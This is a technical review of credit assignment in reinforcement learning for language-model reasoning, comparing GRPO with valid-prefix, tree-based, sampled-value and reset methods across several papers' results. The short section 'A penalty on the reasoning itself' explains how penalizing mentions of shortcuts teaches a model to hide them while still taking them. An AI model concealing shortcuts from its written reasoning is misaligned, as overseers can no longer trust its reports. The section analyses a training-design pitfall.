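In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,000 failed attempts at mathematics problems to prepare for VPPO, a method that rewards the part of an attempt before the first error (the valid prefix). They sampled the attempts at random from the first three epochs of training a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The model numbers its steps, and a process reward model scores each one. The first step to score below 0.8 counts as the first error. By this measure, 88% of the failed attempts begin with at least one correct step. The valid prefix makes up 34% of the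 steps on average and 29% in the median attempt.

In one example, the model has to find the limit of (eˣ − cos x − x)/x² as x approaches 0. It correctly writes out the series for eˣ and cos x and substitutes them into the fraction. In the fifth of seven steps, it adds up the x² terms as 1 + ½ instead of ½ + ½ and gets 3/2 instead of 1. The first four steps are valid, but the first only announces that the solution will recall the two series, so an attempt can have "at least one correct step" before it does any mathematics. The 34% is a share of steps, so it also depends on how finely the model divides its text, whereas the size of the penalty on valid text depends on tokens.

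These figures depend on how accurately the detector locates the first error. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested it on 1,700 wrong solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark with labelled first errors. It picked the right step in 63% of them, an earlier one in 25% and a later one in 7%, and found no error in the rest. On 300 of the model's own attempts, its choice matched that of OpenAI's o1 model 60% of the time, and again it was more often too early than too late. Liu, Yu and colleagues infer that the real valid prefixes are probably longer than measured. That is plausible, although they don't report by how many steps the detector missed.

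### Continuing from a valid prefix

A valid prefix might still lead nowhere, so they also tested whether the model could finish from one. They used the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a US mathematics competition. For each problem the partly trained model made 32 full attempts. They then cut every failed attempt just before its first error and sampled 32 continuations from each valid prefix. The counts are numbers of problems:

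| | At least one continuation succeeded | No continuation succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| At least one full attempt succeeded | 12 | 1 |
| All 32 full attempts failed | 8 | 9 |

Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude from the eight problems in the lower left that models often fail hard problems because they stray from a sound line of reasoning, not because they lack knowledge.

This comparison favors the continuations because there were many more of them. If 88% of 32 failed attempts have a valid prefix, a problem gets about 900 continuations, compared with 32 full attempts. Suppose the model solves a problem 0.3% of the time and the prefixes make no difference. There is then a 91% chance that all 32 full attempts fail, and a 93% chance that at least one of 900 continuations succeeds. More sampling does help on such problems. When a GRPO-trained version of the same model made 128 full attempts instead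 of 32, the share of AIME 2024 and 2025 problems it solved at least once rose from 38% to 50%. A fair test would have compared the continuations with 900 further attempts from the prompt.

Such a test would also measure whether the model succeeds more often from the prefix than from the start, which matters because the update, on average, penalizes a prefix if its value is below the baseline. One success among hundreds of continuations shows only that the value is above zero. GRPO would also rarely have penalized anything on these eight problems, because Liu, Yu and colleagues train with groups of eight answers, and every advantage is zero when all eight are wrong. The result on these problems is better evidence that GRPO wastes usable attempts on hard problems than that it penalizes them.

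### Opposing updates on shared tokens

In *DaGRPO*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute the instability of GRPO to similar right and wrong answers. For a token that a right and a wrong answer share, they add the pushes from both, which gives Fontana and colleagues' sum W for a pair of answers. They argue that when the pushes cancel, the model ignores or even unlearns valid patterns, and that when the pushes don't cancel, the updates pull the parameters back and forth. Unlearning does not follow from cancellation, because a push of zero does not change the token's probability. The updates do pull the parameters back and forth, but this is the sampling noise of trajectory-level credit, which averages out around the right value.

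Xie and colleagues' only direct measurement of the conflict between gradients is a plot for one prompt. It shows the gradients of eight answers by a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and on some parameters they point in nearly opposite directions. Any group with both right and wrong answers should show some of this, because the algorithm makes some answers more likely and others less likely. The plot does not show how much of the opposition occurs on valid steps. They also recorded gradient norms of around 10¹⁰ under GRPO and attribute them to the conflict, but opposing gradients partly cancel, which shrinks their sum and can't itself produce such spikes.

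Their remedy drops whole answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o scores each answer from 1 to 10, using a correct solution by DeepSeek-R1 as a reference. A right answer stays in the update only if it scores at least three points more than the best wrong answer, and a wrong answer stays only if it scores at least three points less than the worst right answer. Suppose two right answers score 9 and two wrong ones score 8 and 3. The filter drops the near miss that scored 8, but it also drops both right answers. Only the answer that scored 3 remains, and its penalty also falls on any valid beginning it shares with the others. As with CPPO, the advantages no longer balance, so the filter can create the problem it is meant to remove.

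It nonetheless did better than GRPO in training. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average over six mathematics benchmarks was 44.1% for GRPO, 45.9% with the filter, and 48.8% when Xie and colleagues also added solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to the groups. More than half of the reported 4.7-point gain therefore came with the added solutions. LUFFY, an earlier method that mixes in such solutions without the filter, reached 47.1%. The filter alone gained 1.8 points, but it used GPT-4o's scores, which contain information that GRPO lacks. Xie and colleagues also did not compare the filter with dropping the same number of answers at random.

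In *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a problem they call shared-prefix contamination. They study training that combines GRPO with distillation, which trains the model to match a teacher's probabilities at every token. Here the teacher is a frozen copy of the model that sees the worked solution. In their example, two attempts at a problem both begin by letting x be the number of apples. One then correctly computes 5 · 3 = 15, and the other computes 5 + 3 = 8. The updates from the reward cancel on the shared beginning, as they do for answers A and B in the baker's problem. The updates from distillation remain, so the beginning drifts toward the teacher's wording.

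The example is a simplified illustration, not a record of training, and it shows a missing signal more than a harmful one. In a second example from Jiang and colleagues, a wrong attempt correctly computes 5 · 4 = 20 before a mistake, and the right attempt in the group again cancels the penalty.

Their measurements are more informative, because a teacher that has seen the solution assesses each token independently. Over four wrong attempts, the teacher's update opposed the reward's at 55% of the positions. The figure was 44% in the four right attempts at the same problems, so most of the disagreement has nothing to do with failure, and the 55% is not a count of wrongly penalized tokens. In a larger sample from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the penalty and the teacher's update, summed over the whole attempt, opposed each other in only 25 of 157 wrong attempts. In the other 132, lowering the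 probability of the whole attempt was broadly compatible with the teacher's update, even though the penalty also fell on any correct steps.

### When right answers become less likely

The cancellation argument covers only tokens that follow exactly the same text. Two answers usually express the same step in different words, but a penalty on one can still lower the probability of the other because the same parameters produce both. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. For each question with both right and wrong answers among eight, they made a single GRPO update, recorded how the log-probability of the right answers changed, and then restored the original parameters.

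Some right answers barely became more likely, and others became less likely. This was common in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on competition problems. When Deng and colleagues removed the penalties by setting all negative advantages to zero, the likelihood of the right answers rose much more, often several times as much, so the penalties were responsible. But in a Qwen mathematics model of the same size, the likelihood of some right answers rose less without the penalties than with them.

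The right answers that gained least were in groups where a wrong answer was nearly right, or was right but in the wrong format. In one group, the question was how many primes below 30 are odd. The wrong answer lists the primes correctly but leaves 29 out of the list of odd ones, so it gives 8 instead of 9. Almost all of its steps also appear in the right answer, in slightly different words.

Deng and colleagues explain the spread with the vector h by which the model represents the text before each token. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix to get the logits. A change to the matrix in one context therefore alters the logits in another, in proportion to the inner product of the two vectors. For token k′ of wrong answer j, they define the score

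$$s_{j,k'}=\sum_{i}\sum_{k}\alpha_{k,k'}\,\langle \mathbf{h}_{i,k},\mathbf{h}_{j,k'}\rangle$$

The sums run over every token k of every right answer i, and α measures how similar the model's prediction errors are at token k and at the token being scored. The higher the score, the more a penalty on the scored token holds back the right answers. A version of the score for whole questions identified five or six of the ten questions with the smallest gains, while a random ranking would find about two. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) derives a similar result for models that use tools, and adds that wrong answers do more harm when the model assigned them a low probability, because an unlikely token gets a larger update.

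The high-scoring tokens were often valid, such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection" in the example. Deng and colleagues' method, NTHR, reduces the penalty on these tokens and leaves it unchanged for the rest of the wrong answer. In the single-update test, exempting these tokens from the penalty helped the right answers more than exempting the same number of random tokens. That comparison is the best evidence so far that penalties on valid steps, rather than penalties in general, hold back right answers.

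The benefit for accuracy is less clear. In five full training runs with models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, NTHR raised the average over five benchmarks by between 0.8 and 2.4 points compared with GRPO. For the Qwen mathematics model, the averages were:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 19.1% |
| No penalties | 39.8% |
| GRPO | 41.1% |
| NTHR | 41.9% |

One of the benchmarks has only 30 problems, and each model answered each problem once. One more solved problem on that benchmark accounts for most of the difference between GRPO and NTHR. The 2.4-point gain with the largest model came from the two smallest benchmarks, while scores fell on two of the other three. Removing the penalties entirely lowered the score by 1.3 points.

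Softening the penalty on near misses may also reduce how much a model learns from them. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that models learn substantially more from near misses than from random wrong answers. This makes sense because a near miss differs from a right answer mainly in the mistake. The valid text around the mistake makes the comparison precise, but the penalty also spreads through that text.

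### Training on wrong answers alone

If penalties on valid steps did serious damage, a model that learned only from penalties should do badly. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 7,500 mathematics problems. One version learned only from right answers, with a reward of +1 for each. A second learned only from wrong answers, with a reward of −1 for each, so nothing offset the penalty on valid steps. A third, W-REINFORCE, learned from both, but with the reward for right answers multiplied by 0.1.

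The table gives the share of problems solved in one attempt, and the share solved at least once in 256.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
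| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| W-REINFORCE | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Training with penalties alone gave nearly the same single-attempt accuracy as GRPO and kept the variety of the model's outputs. Training on right answers alone removed much of that variety. With a 4-billion-parameter model that already reasoned well, penalties alone matched GRPO, and training on right answers alone brought no improvement.

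The earlier result about averages makes this less surprising. If p is the chance of a right answer, rewarding only right answers and penalizing only wrong ones both give an average update of ∇p. They are the policy gradient with baselines of 0 and 1, respectively, and W-REINFORCE corresponds to a baseline of about 0.91. Clipping, reused samples and division by length keep the averages from being exactly equal, but the main difference between the versions is the noise in their updates.

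A small example shows what the noise does. Suppose that after a valid prefix, the model chooses a mistaken step 50% of the time, a correct step A 30% of the time and a different correct step B 20% of the time. The update pushes the three logits as follows:

| Update | Mistake | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalize the mistake | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Reward A | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| Reward B | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |

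Weighted by how often each step occurs, the penalty produces average changes of −0.25, +0.15 and +0.10, and the two rewards together produce the same changes. But rewarding one correct step lowers the other, so whichever the model samples first gains an advantage that later samples can reinforce. The penalty divides the freed probability among the alternatives in proportion to their existing probabilities. Zhu and colleagues derive the same pattern and add that a penalty hardly affects a token the model is almost certain of. Many tokens in a valid prefix are almost certain, which limits the damage to them.

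Deng and colleagues' results are compatible with this because they measured the log-probability of particular right answers, not the overall chance of producing a right answer. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over all its tokens, and most of them do not decide whether the answer is right. Penalizing a near miss may make the exact wording of the steps it shares with a right answer less likely, while making the correct choice at the point of the mistake more likely. The sum can then fall even though the chance of a right answer rises, because probability can move from one wording of a valid step to another. Training only on right answers does best by Deng and colleagues' measure because it directly raises the probability of the answers being measured, yet it lowered accuracy in their own full run and reduced variety in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

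The models also differ. Zhu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model solved 63% of the MATH test problems before training, so a baseline of 1 was closer to its success rate than a baseline of 0. Penalties alone would be noisier for a model that usually fails, and they work only if the model already gives some probability to a correct alternative. Zhu and colleagues limit their recommendation to models with strong prior knowledge. Their experiment shows that a model can learn well even when nothing offsets the penalties on valid steps. It did not test sparing those steps, so it does not rule out the modest improvement that Deng and colleagues report.

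### A penalty on the reasoning itself

A penalty can also fall on the wrong text. For example, a developer might mean to penalize a model for taking shortcuts but instead penalize it for mentioning them in its written reasoning.

Trajectory-level credit also lowers the probability of reasoning that has nothing wrong with it, but the size of the penalty depends on the result. If a checker catches a shortcut in the final work, the penalty also applies to the sentence that mentioned it, and such sentences become rarer to the extent that they lead to shortcuts. An attempt that takes the same shortcut without mentioning it gets the same penalty, so the model gains nothing by omitting the sentence. If the penalty instead depends on the reasoning text, the model can avoid it just by omitting the sentence. More samples reduce the error of a trajectory-level penalty, because its average follows the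 prefix value. With a penalty on mentions, more samples would only teach the model more reliably to omit them. Masking the text before a branch point would not help either if the penalized sentence came after it.

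## Experiments that compare continuations of a common beginning

Comparing several continuations of the same beginning can show whether that beginning was at fault, which a single failed attempt can't. Any difference in the continuations' results comes from what followed the beginning. For plain text, the trainer only has to feed the text so far back into the model and sample again. If an agent has changed files or web pages, the trainer must also restore its environment. The methods below differ in where the continuations come from and whether the model also trains on them.

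### A tree made from the answers already sampled

GRPO already samples several answers to each question, and some of them begin alike. Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, use this overlap in a method called TEMPO, which needs no critic and no extra samples. It merges the answers into the tree that Sullivan and Koller found implicit in GRPO, where the value V of a node is the average reward of all the answers that pass through it. TEMPO adds the change in this value to the GRPO advantage:

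$$\hat A_{i,t}=\frac{1}{\mathrm{std}(r)}\Big[\,r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\Big]$$

Here s_t is the text before token t, and s_{t+1} is that text plus token t. Between branch points, the same answers pass through both nodes, so the value stays the same and the token keeps its GRPO advantage.

The four answers to the baker's problem make a small tree. A is right, B slips in the last line, C gets the right total through two errors that cancel out, and D starts with the other multiplication and gets it wrong. GRPO gives +1 to every token of A and C, and −1 to every token of B and D. If each number is one token, the answers branch in three places:

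| Token | Answers | Value before and after | Correction | TEMPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (first number) | A, B, C | 0.50, 0.67 | +0.33 | A and C +1.33, B −0.67 |
| 5 (first number) | D | 0.50, 0.00 | −1.00 | D −2.00 |
| 84 (after 6 × 14 =) | A, B | 0.67, 0.50 | −0.33 | A +0.67, B −1.33 |
| 74 (after 6 × 14 =) | C | 0.67, 1.00 | +0.67 | C +1.67 |
| 107 (after 144 − 37 =) | A | 0.50, 1.00 | +1.00 | A +2.00 |
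| 117 (after 144 − 37 =) | B | 0.50, 0.00 | −1.00 | B −2.00 |

At the last branch, the correction works as intended and doubles the usual penalty on B's slip. The rest of B's correct arithmetic still gets −1, because the tree doesn't branch there. At the multiplication, the correction makes the credit assignment worse. The correct 84, which had a net push of zero under GRPO, now has −0.67, and the false 74 gets more credit than before. This is because C happened to reach the right answer despite writing 74, and the tree has only three answers from which to judge the choice between 84 and 74.

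When n answers reach a branch point, TEMPO's corrections for them add up, in the first update from a batch, to the push that GRPO would give at that token if it compared those n answers only with one another. The correction exactly doubles GRPO's push if the whole group reaches the branch point, as it does for the 6 and the 5 in the table, and is zero if only one answer gets there. On average, then, TEMPO pushes each decision in the same direction as GRPO, but gives up to twice the weight to decisions that many answers face, which are mostly early ones. TEMPO uses no information beyond the final rewards that GRPO already had.

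When answers rarely overlap, most tokens come after the last branch and TEMPO is almost the same as GRPO. Tran and colleagues examined this using groups of seven answers and sorted the questions by how many branches their trees had in the first epoch. Training accuracy rose fastest on the questions with the most branches and slowest on those with the minimum of seven, where the corrections largely vanish. However, this compares different questions, and those on which a model's answers overlap may simply be easier to learn.

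Tran and colleagues also collected the tokens at which answers most often branched. In mathematics these included "let", "solve" and "suppose", which often mark a choice of approach. In medicine they included "year-old", "pain" and "fever". The researchers regard these as diagnostic decision points too, but the words are just as likely to come from small differences in how the answers restate the patient's case.

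In training, TEMPO did better than GRPO on all six benchmarks with both Qwen models tested. With six answers per question, accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 82.4% to 87.0% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 87.6% to 91.0% for the 4-billion-parameter one. On medical exam questions, the gains were about three points. The larger model reached GRPO's best accuracy 1.4 times faster in mathematics and 1.6 times faster in medicine. The size of the effect is uncertain, though. In a separate test with groups of three to nine answers, the smaller model gained only 0.5 to 2 points on MATH, compared with 4.6 in the main comparison, and the paper doesn't report the spread between repeated runs for either test. Answers were also limited to 1,024 tokens. A shared opening of fifty tokens is about 5% of an answer that long, but only 0.25% of a 20,000-token solution.

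### Measuring prefix values with extra samples

If no other answer shares a prefix, its value has to be estimated by sampling continuations from it. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) replaces PPO's critic with this kind of sampling at every step of every training attempt. After each step, which is a line or sentence of the solution, the current model generates nine continuations, and the share that reach the right answer is the estimated value of the prefix. A step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it, and every token in the step receives that advantage. The continuations are used only to estimate these values, and the model trains only on the original attempts.

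In one of their examples, the task is to find g(4), given that f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x. The model restates the second equation, then tries to find f(x) when x is 4, although it needs the x for which f(x) is 4. The restatement gets an advantage of 0 and the mistaken line gets −0.6. The three remaining lines also get 0, because the attempt was already going to fail. GRPO would have given all five lines the same penalty.

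Nine samples give a rough estimate, with a standard error of 0.17 for a value near one half. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.24. In another example, the model correctly writes (4 + 3c)/7 + 2 as a single fraction. One correct line gets −0.3 and the next +0.4, although Kazemnejad and colleagues note that neither is meaningfully wrong or insightful. VinePPO can therefore still penalize valid steps by chance, but the errors average out because the estimates are unbiased with any number of continuations.

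Sampling extra continuations is more useful deep in a solution, at a prefix that new attempts from the prompt would almost never reach. In the earlier example of two openings that succeed 60% and 20% of the time, the better one has an expected advantage of +0.2. Estimating this from a single attempt's outcome gives a standard deviation of 0.49, and using nine continuations from before the opening and nine from after it reduces that to 0.23. But for a choice this early, eighteen more full attempts would give at least as good an estimate, along with evidence about later choices.

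### What was wrong with the critic

To find out why VinePPO beat PPO, Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the true value of many prefixes from 256 continuations each. PPO's critic explained 70% to 90% of the variation in values, so it was well trained by the usual measure. But when they sampled five possible next steps from the same point, the critic gave the highest value to the best step hardly more often than chance for most of training. A critic can explain most of the variation by distinguishing easy questions from hard ones, whereas credit assignment depends on the much smaller differences between steps in the same solution. The critic also became less accurate toward the end of a solution, while VinePPO's sampled estimates became more accurate because the outcome was nearly settled by then.

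PPO and VinePPO differ both in their value estimates and in how they pass credit back through a solution, although Kazemnejad and colleagues say that only the value estimates differ. After a search for good settings, they set PPO's λ to 1, so a late mistake counts against every earlier token. VinePPO uses the change in value from one step to the next, which corresponds to λ = 0. The two differences may be hard to separate in practice, because a rule that relies entirely on changes in value works badly with a critic that can't rank steps.

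VinePPO had the highest accuracy on both grade-school and competition mathematics, with both the 1.1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models. All methods trained on the same number of attempts, but VinePPO sampled far more text to score them. If a solution has m steps of equal length, sampling K continuations from each step takes about Km/2 times as many tokens as the solution. For a competition problem with eight steps and K = 9, that is 36 times as many. The time per training iteration grew by a much smaller factor, from 80 to 380 seconds for the small model and from 312 to 583 for the larger one, because sampling a token takes much less time than training on it and VinePPO has no critic to train.

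Although its training steps were slower, VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in less total time. It needed 9 times fewer steps with the small model and 2.8 times fewer with the larger one. Kazemnejad and colleagues report that this cut total time by factors of 3.0 and 1.51, although the average step times imply a factor of only about 1.9 for the small model. Increasing the number of continuations per reasoning step from one to three and then nine raised accuracy and shortened the total time. However, the solutions were limited to 1,024 tokens. With nine continuations per step, a chain of a hundred reasoning steps would require generating about 450 times as many tokens as the chain itself contains.

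### Measuring at fewer points

*Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reduces this computation by dividing an answer into segments and estimating the value only at their boundaries, which can fall mid-sentence. For short answers, the paper's SPO-chain method places a boundary after every fifth token to which the model gave a probability below 0.9. At these tokens, the answer could have gone another way. In one example, the model has to multiply 24 trees by $300 but writes 600 × 300, and the digit 6 is one of these low-probability tokens. SPO-chain applies each segment's advantage only to such tokens.

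The 1.1-billion-parameter model from the VinePPO experiments reached 56.7% on grade-school problems when trained with SPO-chain, compared with 45.7% with GRPO. SPO-chain also scored higher than VinePPO and took less time to sample. Placing segment boundaries after every second uncertain token worked slightly better than placing them after every fifth, and placing them after every hundredth worked much worse.

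Most of the gain over GRPO did not require measuring values at all:

| Training | All tokens | Uncertain tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| SPO-chain | 55.0% | 56.7% |

GRPO with the mask on confident tokens still gives a whole attempt one number, so it can't separate a late mistake from the correct steps before it. Yet it gained 7.9 of the 11 points. Guo and colleagues suggest that the mask directs credit to the tokens that matter and may also reduce overfitting. Measuring values per segment added 9.3 points without the mask and 3.1 with it. These gains support measuring values per segment, but comparing the combined method only with plain GRPO would have greatly overstated the benefit.

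For long answers, Guo and colleagues use a tree, SPO-tree. The model writes six fixed-length segments from the question, continues each with six more, and then writes six complete endings for each of the resulting 36 segments, giving 216 answers. The value of a node is the average over everything below it, and its advantage is its value minus the average value of its siblings. Unlike VinePPO, SPO-tree trains on all the text in the tree except segments with zero advantage. Because the answers share beginnings, a tree with 600-token segments and 2,000-token answers takes about 198,000 tokens, compared with 432,000 for 216 separate answers. To avoid training on one question too heavily at once, they spread each tree over eight training iterations, so some of the data comes from a slightly older version of the model.

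They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics, with answers limited to 2,000 and later 4,000 tokens. The results on the MATH500 benchmark depend strongly on how much the model may write during the test:

| Limit in the test | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4,000 tokens | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32,000 tokens | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

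SPO-tree's lead over GRPO shrinks from 11.6 points to 0.8 when the model has enough tokens to finish. SPO-tree seems mainly to have taught the model to reach the answer in fewer tokens, which is also Guo and colleagues' explanation. Better credit assignment could have caused this, since steps that add nothing no longer share in the reward for a right answer. But according to their listed settings, SPO-tree used the mask on confident tokens in this comparison and GRPO did not, even though the mask had raised GRPO's score by eight points on grade-school problems.

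### Resetting at the step the model blames

Samanta and colleagues published their study of resets in May 2026. Like SPO-tree, their methods train on the continuations, but they sample them from only one point. In the default set-up, the model first writes full attempts at a question until one fails. The update uses four other full attempts and four continuations from a point in the failed one, but not the failed attempt itself. RRPO chooses this point at random among the steps. In SRPO, the model is shown its failed attempt, told that the answer is wrong, and asked for the number of the first incorrect step. The continuations start just before that step.

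Each half has its own mean and standard deviation, and a mask excludes the prefix from the continuations' update. The mask is exact for the choices after the reset because the current model wrote the prefix. Suppose SRPO resets answer B in the baker's problem to the point before its last line, and three of the four continuations get 107. Those three receive an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth receives −1.73, applied only to the last line. The three correct lines before it receive no update from these continuations.

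Removing the failed attempt makes the rest look too successful, although it is meant to leave a fair sample of full attempts. If the model succeeds 30% of the time, the four remaining attempts succeed about 37% of the time. With right-or-wrong rewards, this changes only how much weight a question gets, because the remaining right and wrong attempts are still typical of their kind.

Samanta and colleagues have the model write one step at a time, with a marker at the end of each, so that it can restart between complete thoughts. An attempt can have up to 20 steps of at most 256 tokens each.

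### Why the choice of reset point should matter

The theorem concerns conservative policy iteration, an older algorithm that estimates the advantages of actions at sampled states and then moves the policy slightly toward the better actions. A state is improvable if at least one action there has an advantage of τ or more, and p is the probability that a randomly chosen point in the model's attempts is improvable. One version of the algorithm resets to random points, while the other uses an oracle to recognize improvable states and samples and updates only there.

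| | Samples needed | Guaranteed improvement per update |
|---|---|---|
| Random resets | N₀/(τ²p²) | τ²p²/(8HR) |
| Resets chosen by the oracle | N₀/τ² | τ²p/(16HR) |

H is the number of steps in an attempt, R is the maximum reward per step, and N₀ is the same for both. The oracle therefore multiplies the number of samples by p² and the guaranteed improvement by 1/(2p). If one state in ten is improvable (p = 0.1), the oracle cuts the number of samples to a hundredth and makes the guaranteed improvement five times as large.

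The reduction in samples comes from a stronger signal. An advantage of τ that exists in only a share p of states averages τp over random states. The noise is the same in both versions, and the number of samples needed to detect a signal grows with the inverse square of its size. The larger improvement comes from the step size. An update that changes the policy only in improvable states disturbs the rest of the attempt less, so the algorithm can safely take a step larger by a factor of 1/p. Samanta and colleagues also construct a one-step problem to show that random resets do require more samples. With too few, the algorithm has at least an 18% chance of estimating that no improvement is possible.

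The theorem compares targeted resets with random ones, so it does not show that resets are better than full attempts. N₀ also grows with the number of possible actions, which is practically unlimited when each action is a whole reasoning step. A larger problem is that the model's choice of its first error may not match the oracle's choice of an improvable state. A state just before an error is improvable only if the model has a realistic chance of finishing from there, and on a hard problem it may fail whatever it writes next. An attempt can also contain an improvable state without any error, for instance where the model chose a correct but laborious approach over one it usually completes.

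### Can a model find its own mistake?

SRPO depends on the model recognizing where it went wrong. Tyen and colleagues found in 2024 that language models were poor at this, although they could correct a mistake once someone pointed it out. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. The models found the first error more accurately when a solution was written as separate steps than when it was continuous text, and larger models were more accurate than smaller ones.

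They also had the models restart from the error and try again. The models corrected 34% more wrong solutions when working with numbered steps than with the same text joined together. Part of that gap may come from the answer format, because the model gave a step number in the first case but had to quote the faulty passage in the second, which leaves more room for mistakes. In both cases the model was told that its answer was wrong, as in SRPO.

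The reset study checked a 7-billion-parameter model after SRPO training on programming problems, using Claude Opus 4.5 to mark the first error. In attempts averaging 17 steps, the model chose a step at or before the one Claude marked about half the time. Otherwise it chose a later step, so the prefix still contained the error. In 98% of cases the model replied with just a number.

At least one of the four continuations succeeded from 28.7% of the clean prefixes, compared with 16.3% of those that still contained the error. Some of this difference may come from the problems themselves, because an error that is easy to find may also be easy to fix. A clean prefix can also be very short. If a model always identified its first step as the error, all its prefixes would be clean, but each reset would simply be a new attempt from the beginning.

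The mask also prevents an error in the prefix from getting credit when a continuation recovers from it and succeeds. The model then trains on how to recover from the error, which is useful, but it has to train on the full attempts to learn to avoid it.

### Results on reasoning benchmarks

Samanta and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 with 7 billion, on 400 olympiad-style mathematics problems. Each method had about eight rollouts per problem and went through the problems twice, which makes only about 25 batches. They repeated each run with three random seeds and tested the models on ten benchmarks. SRPO had the best score on seven of them with Qwen and on six with OLMo, and they describe random resets as comparable to GRPO. The table shows some of the scores in percent, with the standard deviation over the three seeds:

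| Model and benchmark | Before training | GRPO | RRPO (random) | SRPO (self-chosen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, olympiad problems | 26.0 | 25.0 ± 1.5 | 25.7 ± 0.9 | 25.5 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen, commonsense | 65.8 | 66.1 ± 16.7 | 77.7 ± 2.3 | 80.6 ± 0.9 |
| Qwen, materials science | 30.0 | 29.4 ± 5.7 | 37.5 ± 2.9 | 39.3 ± 2.6 |
| Qwen, physics | 26.6 | 26.9 ± 6.8 | 39.8 ± 13.0 | 45.5 ± 11.8 |
| OLMo, commonsense | 72.2 | 72.3 ± 0.6 | 56.9 ± 25.7 | 74.8 ± 1.0 |
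| OLMo, materials science | 44.6 | 51.3 ± 2.6 | 37.9 ± 18.9 | 55.9 ± 0.6 |
| OLMo, physics | 45.4 | 42.3 ± 5.4 | 33.9 ± 12.1 | 54.5 ± 2.0 |

The most surprising result is in the first row, where the Qwen model did not improve with any method on new problems of the kind it trained on. The large gains are on commonsense and science questions, which were not in the training data. Samanta and colleagues interpret these gains as generalization, but it is more likely that some runs learned to handle the step-by-step format reliably, for example by always finishing with an answer in the required form, and others did not. It is hard to see how 25 batches of mathematics could teach a model materials science, or why GRPO's score on commonsense questions should vary by 17 points with the random seed. SRPO may be better at teaching the format, which would be useful but would be little evidence of whether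 it gives credit to the right steps of an argument.

Random resets also produced different results on the two models, although they are described as comparable to GRPO. With Qwen, they achieved most of SRPO's gain on the three benchmarks in the table where SRPO gained, so choosing the reset point added little there. With OLMo, they did much worse than GRPO on the same three benchmarks, with spreads of 12 to 26 points. On these benchmarks, the evidence for choosing the reset point carefully therefore comes mostly from three OLMo runs that varied widely. In the same comparison, SPO-tree barely changed Qwen's scores, but its budget of about eight rollouts was very small compared with the 216 its developers used.

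Samanta and colleagues also tried spending all eight rollouts on continuations, either four from each of two prefixes or eight from one. The even mix of full attempts and continuations did best on most benchmarks with both models, probably because an update that masks every prefix doesn't directly teach the model how to begin. The mix has fewer comparisons at the reset point, so the result suggests that training on the beginning helps more than the extra comparisons would.

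### Results on code

SRPO had its clearest advantage in programming. Samanta and colleagues trained the OLMo model on 383 medium-difficulty problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, using the share of unit tests passed as the reward. SRPO reached the same pass rates as GRPO two to three times faster and ended higher. Random resets performed much like GRPO, so the choice of reset point evidently mattered. But training and evaluation used the same problems with different unit tests, so the results show how quickly the model learned to solve these problems, not how well it would do on new ones.

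Each SRPO training step took about 1.5 times as long as a GRPO step, not counting evaluation. It produced only 8% more tokens, but it took longer because the continuations can't begin until the model has written a failed attempt and found the error in it. If the speed-up refers to training steps, the speed-up in training time is about 1.3 to 2 times.

Most of the continuations gave the model no training signal, because all four in a group had the same result, which makes every advantage zero. This happened in 87.5% of the groups in the first training step, when only 3.9% of the continuations succeeded. By the eleventh and last step, the success rate was 12.5%, and the share of groups without a signal had fallen to 65.6%. Among the groups of full attempts, that share ranged from 31% to 66%. Restarting from failures selects problems that are hard for the model, and half of the prefixes still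 contained the error. More accurate error detection would reduce the number of flawed prefixes, but the success rate was low even from prefixes without the error, which suggests that all four continuations would still fail in many groups.

Where both halves of the data gave a signal, the update per token was typically 1.2 times as large in the continuations. Samanta and colleagues attribute this to the mask, which concentrates the update on the suffix. The increase comes from dividing each continuation's advantage by the length of its suffix instead of the length of the whole answer. Dividing by a fixed number would remove the increase, but the mask would still keep the prefix out of the update.

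## Experiments in which a judge marks the first error

SRPO relies on the model's own guess about where an attempt went wrong. Alternatively, a separate judge, usually a process reward model, can read the attempt and mark its first wrong step. This requires no extra continuations, and because the judge reads each attempt separately, it can provide a training signal even when every answer in a group is wrong. Developers first tried using process reward models more simply, to reward every step, but the results were poor.

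### Step scores as rewards

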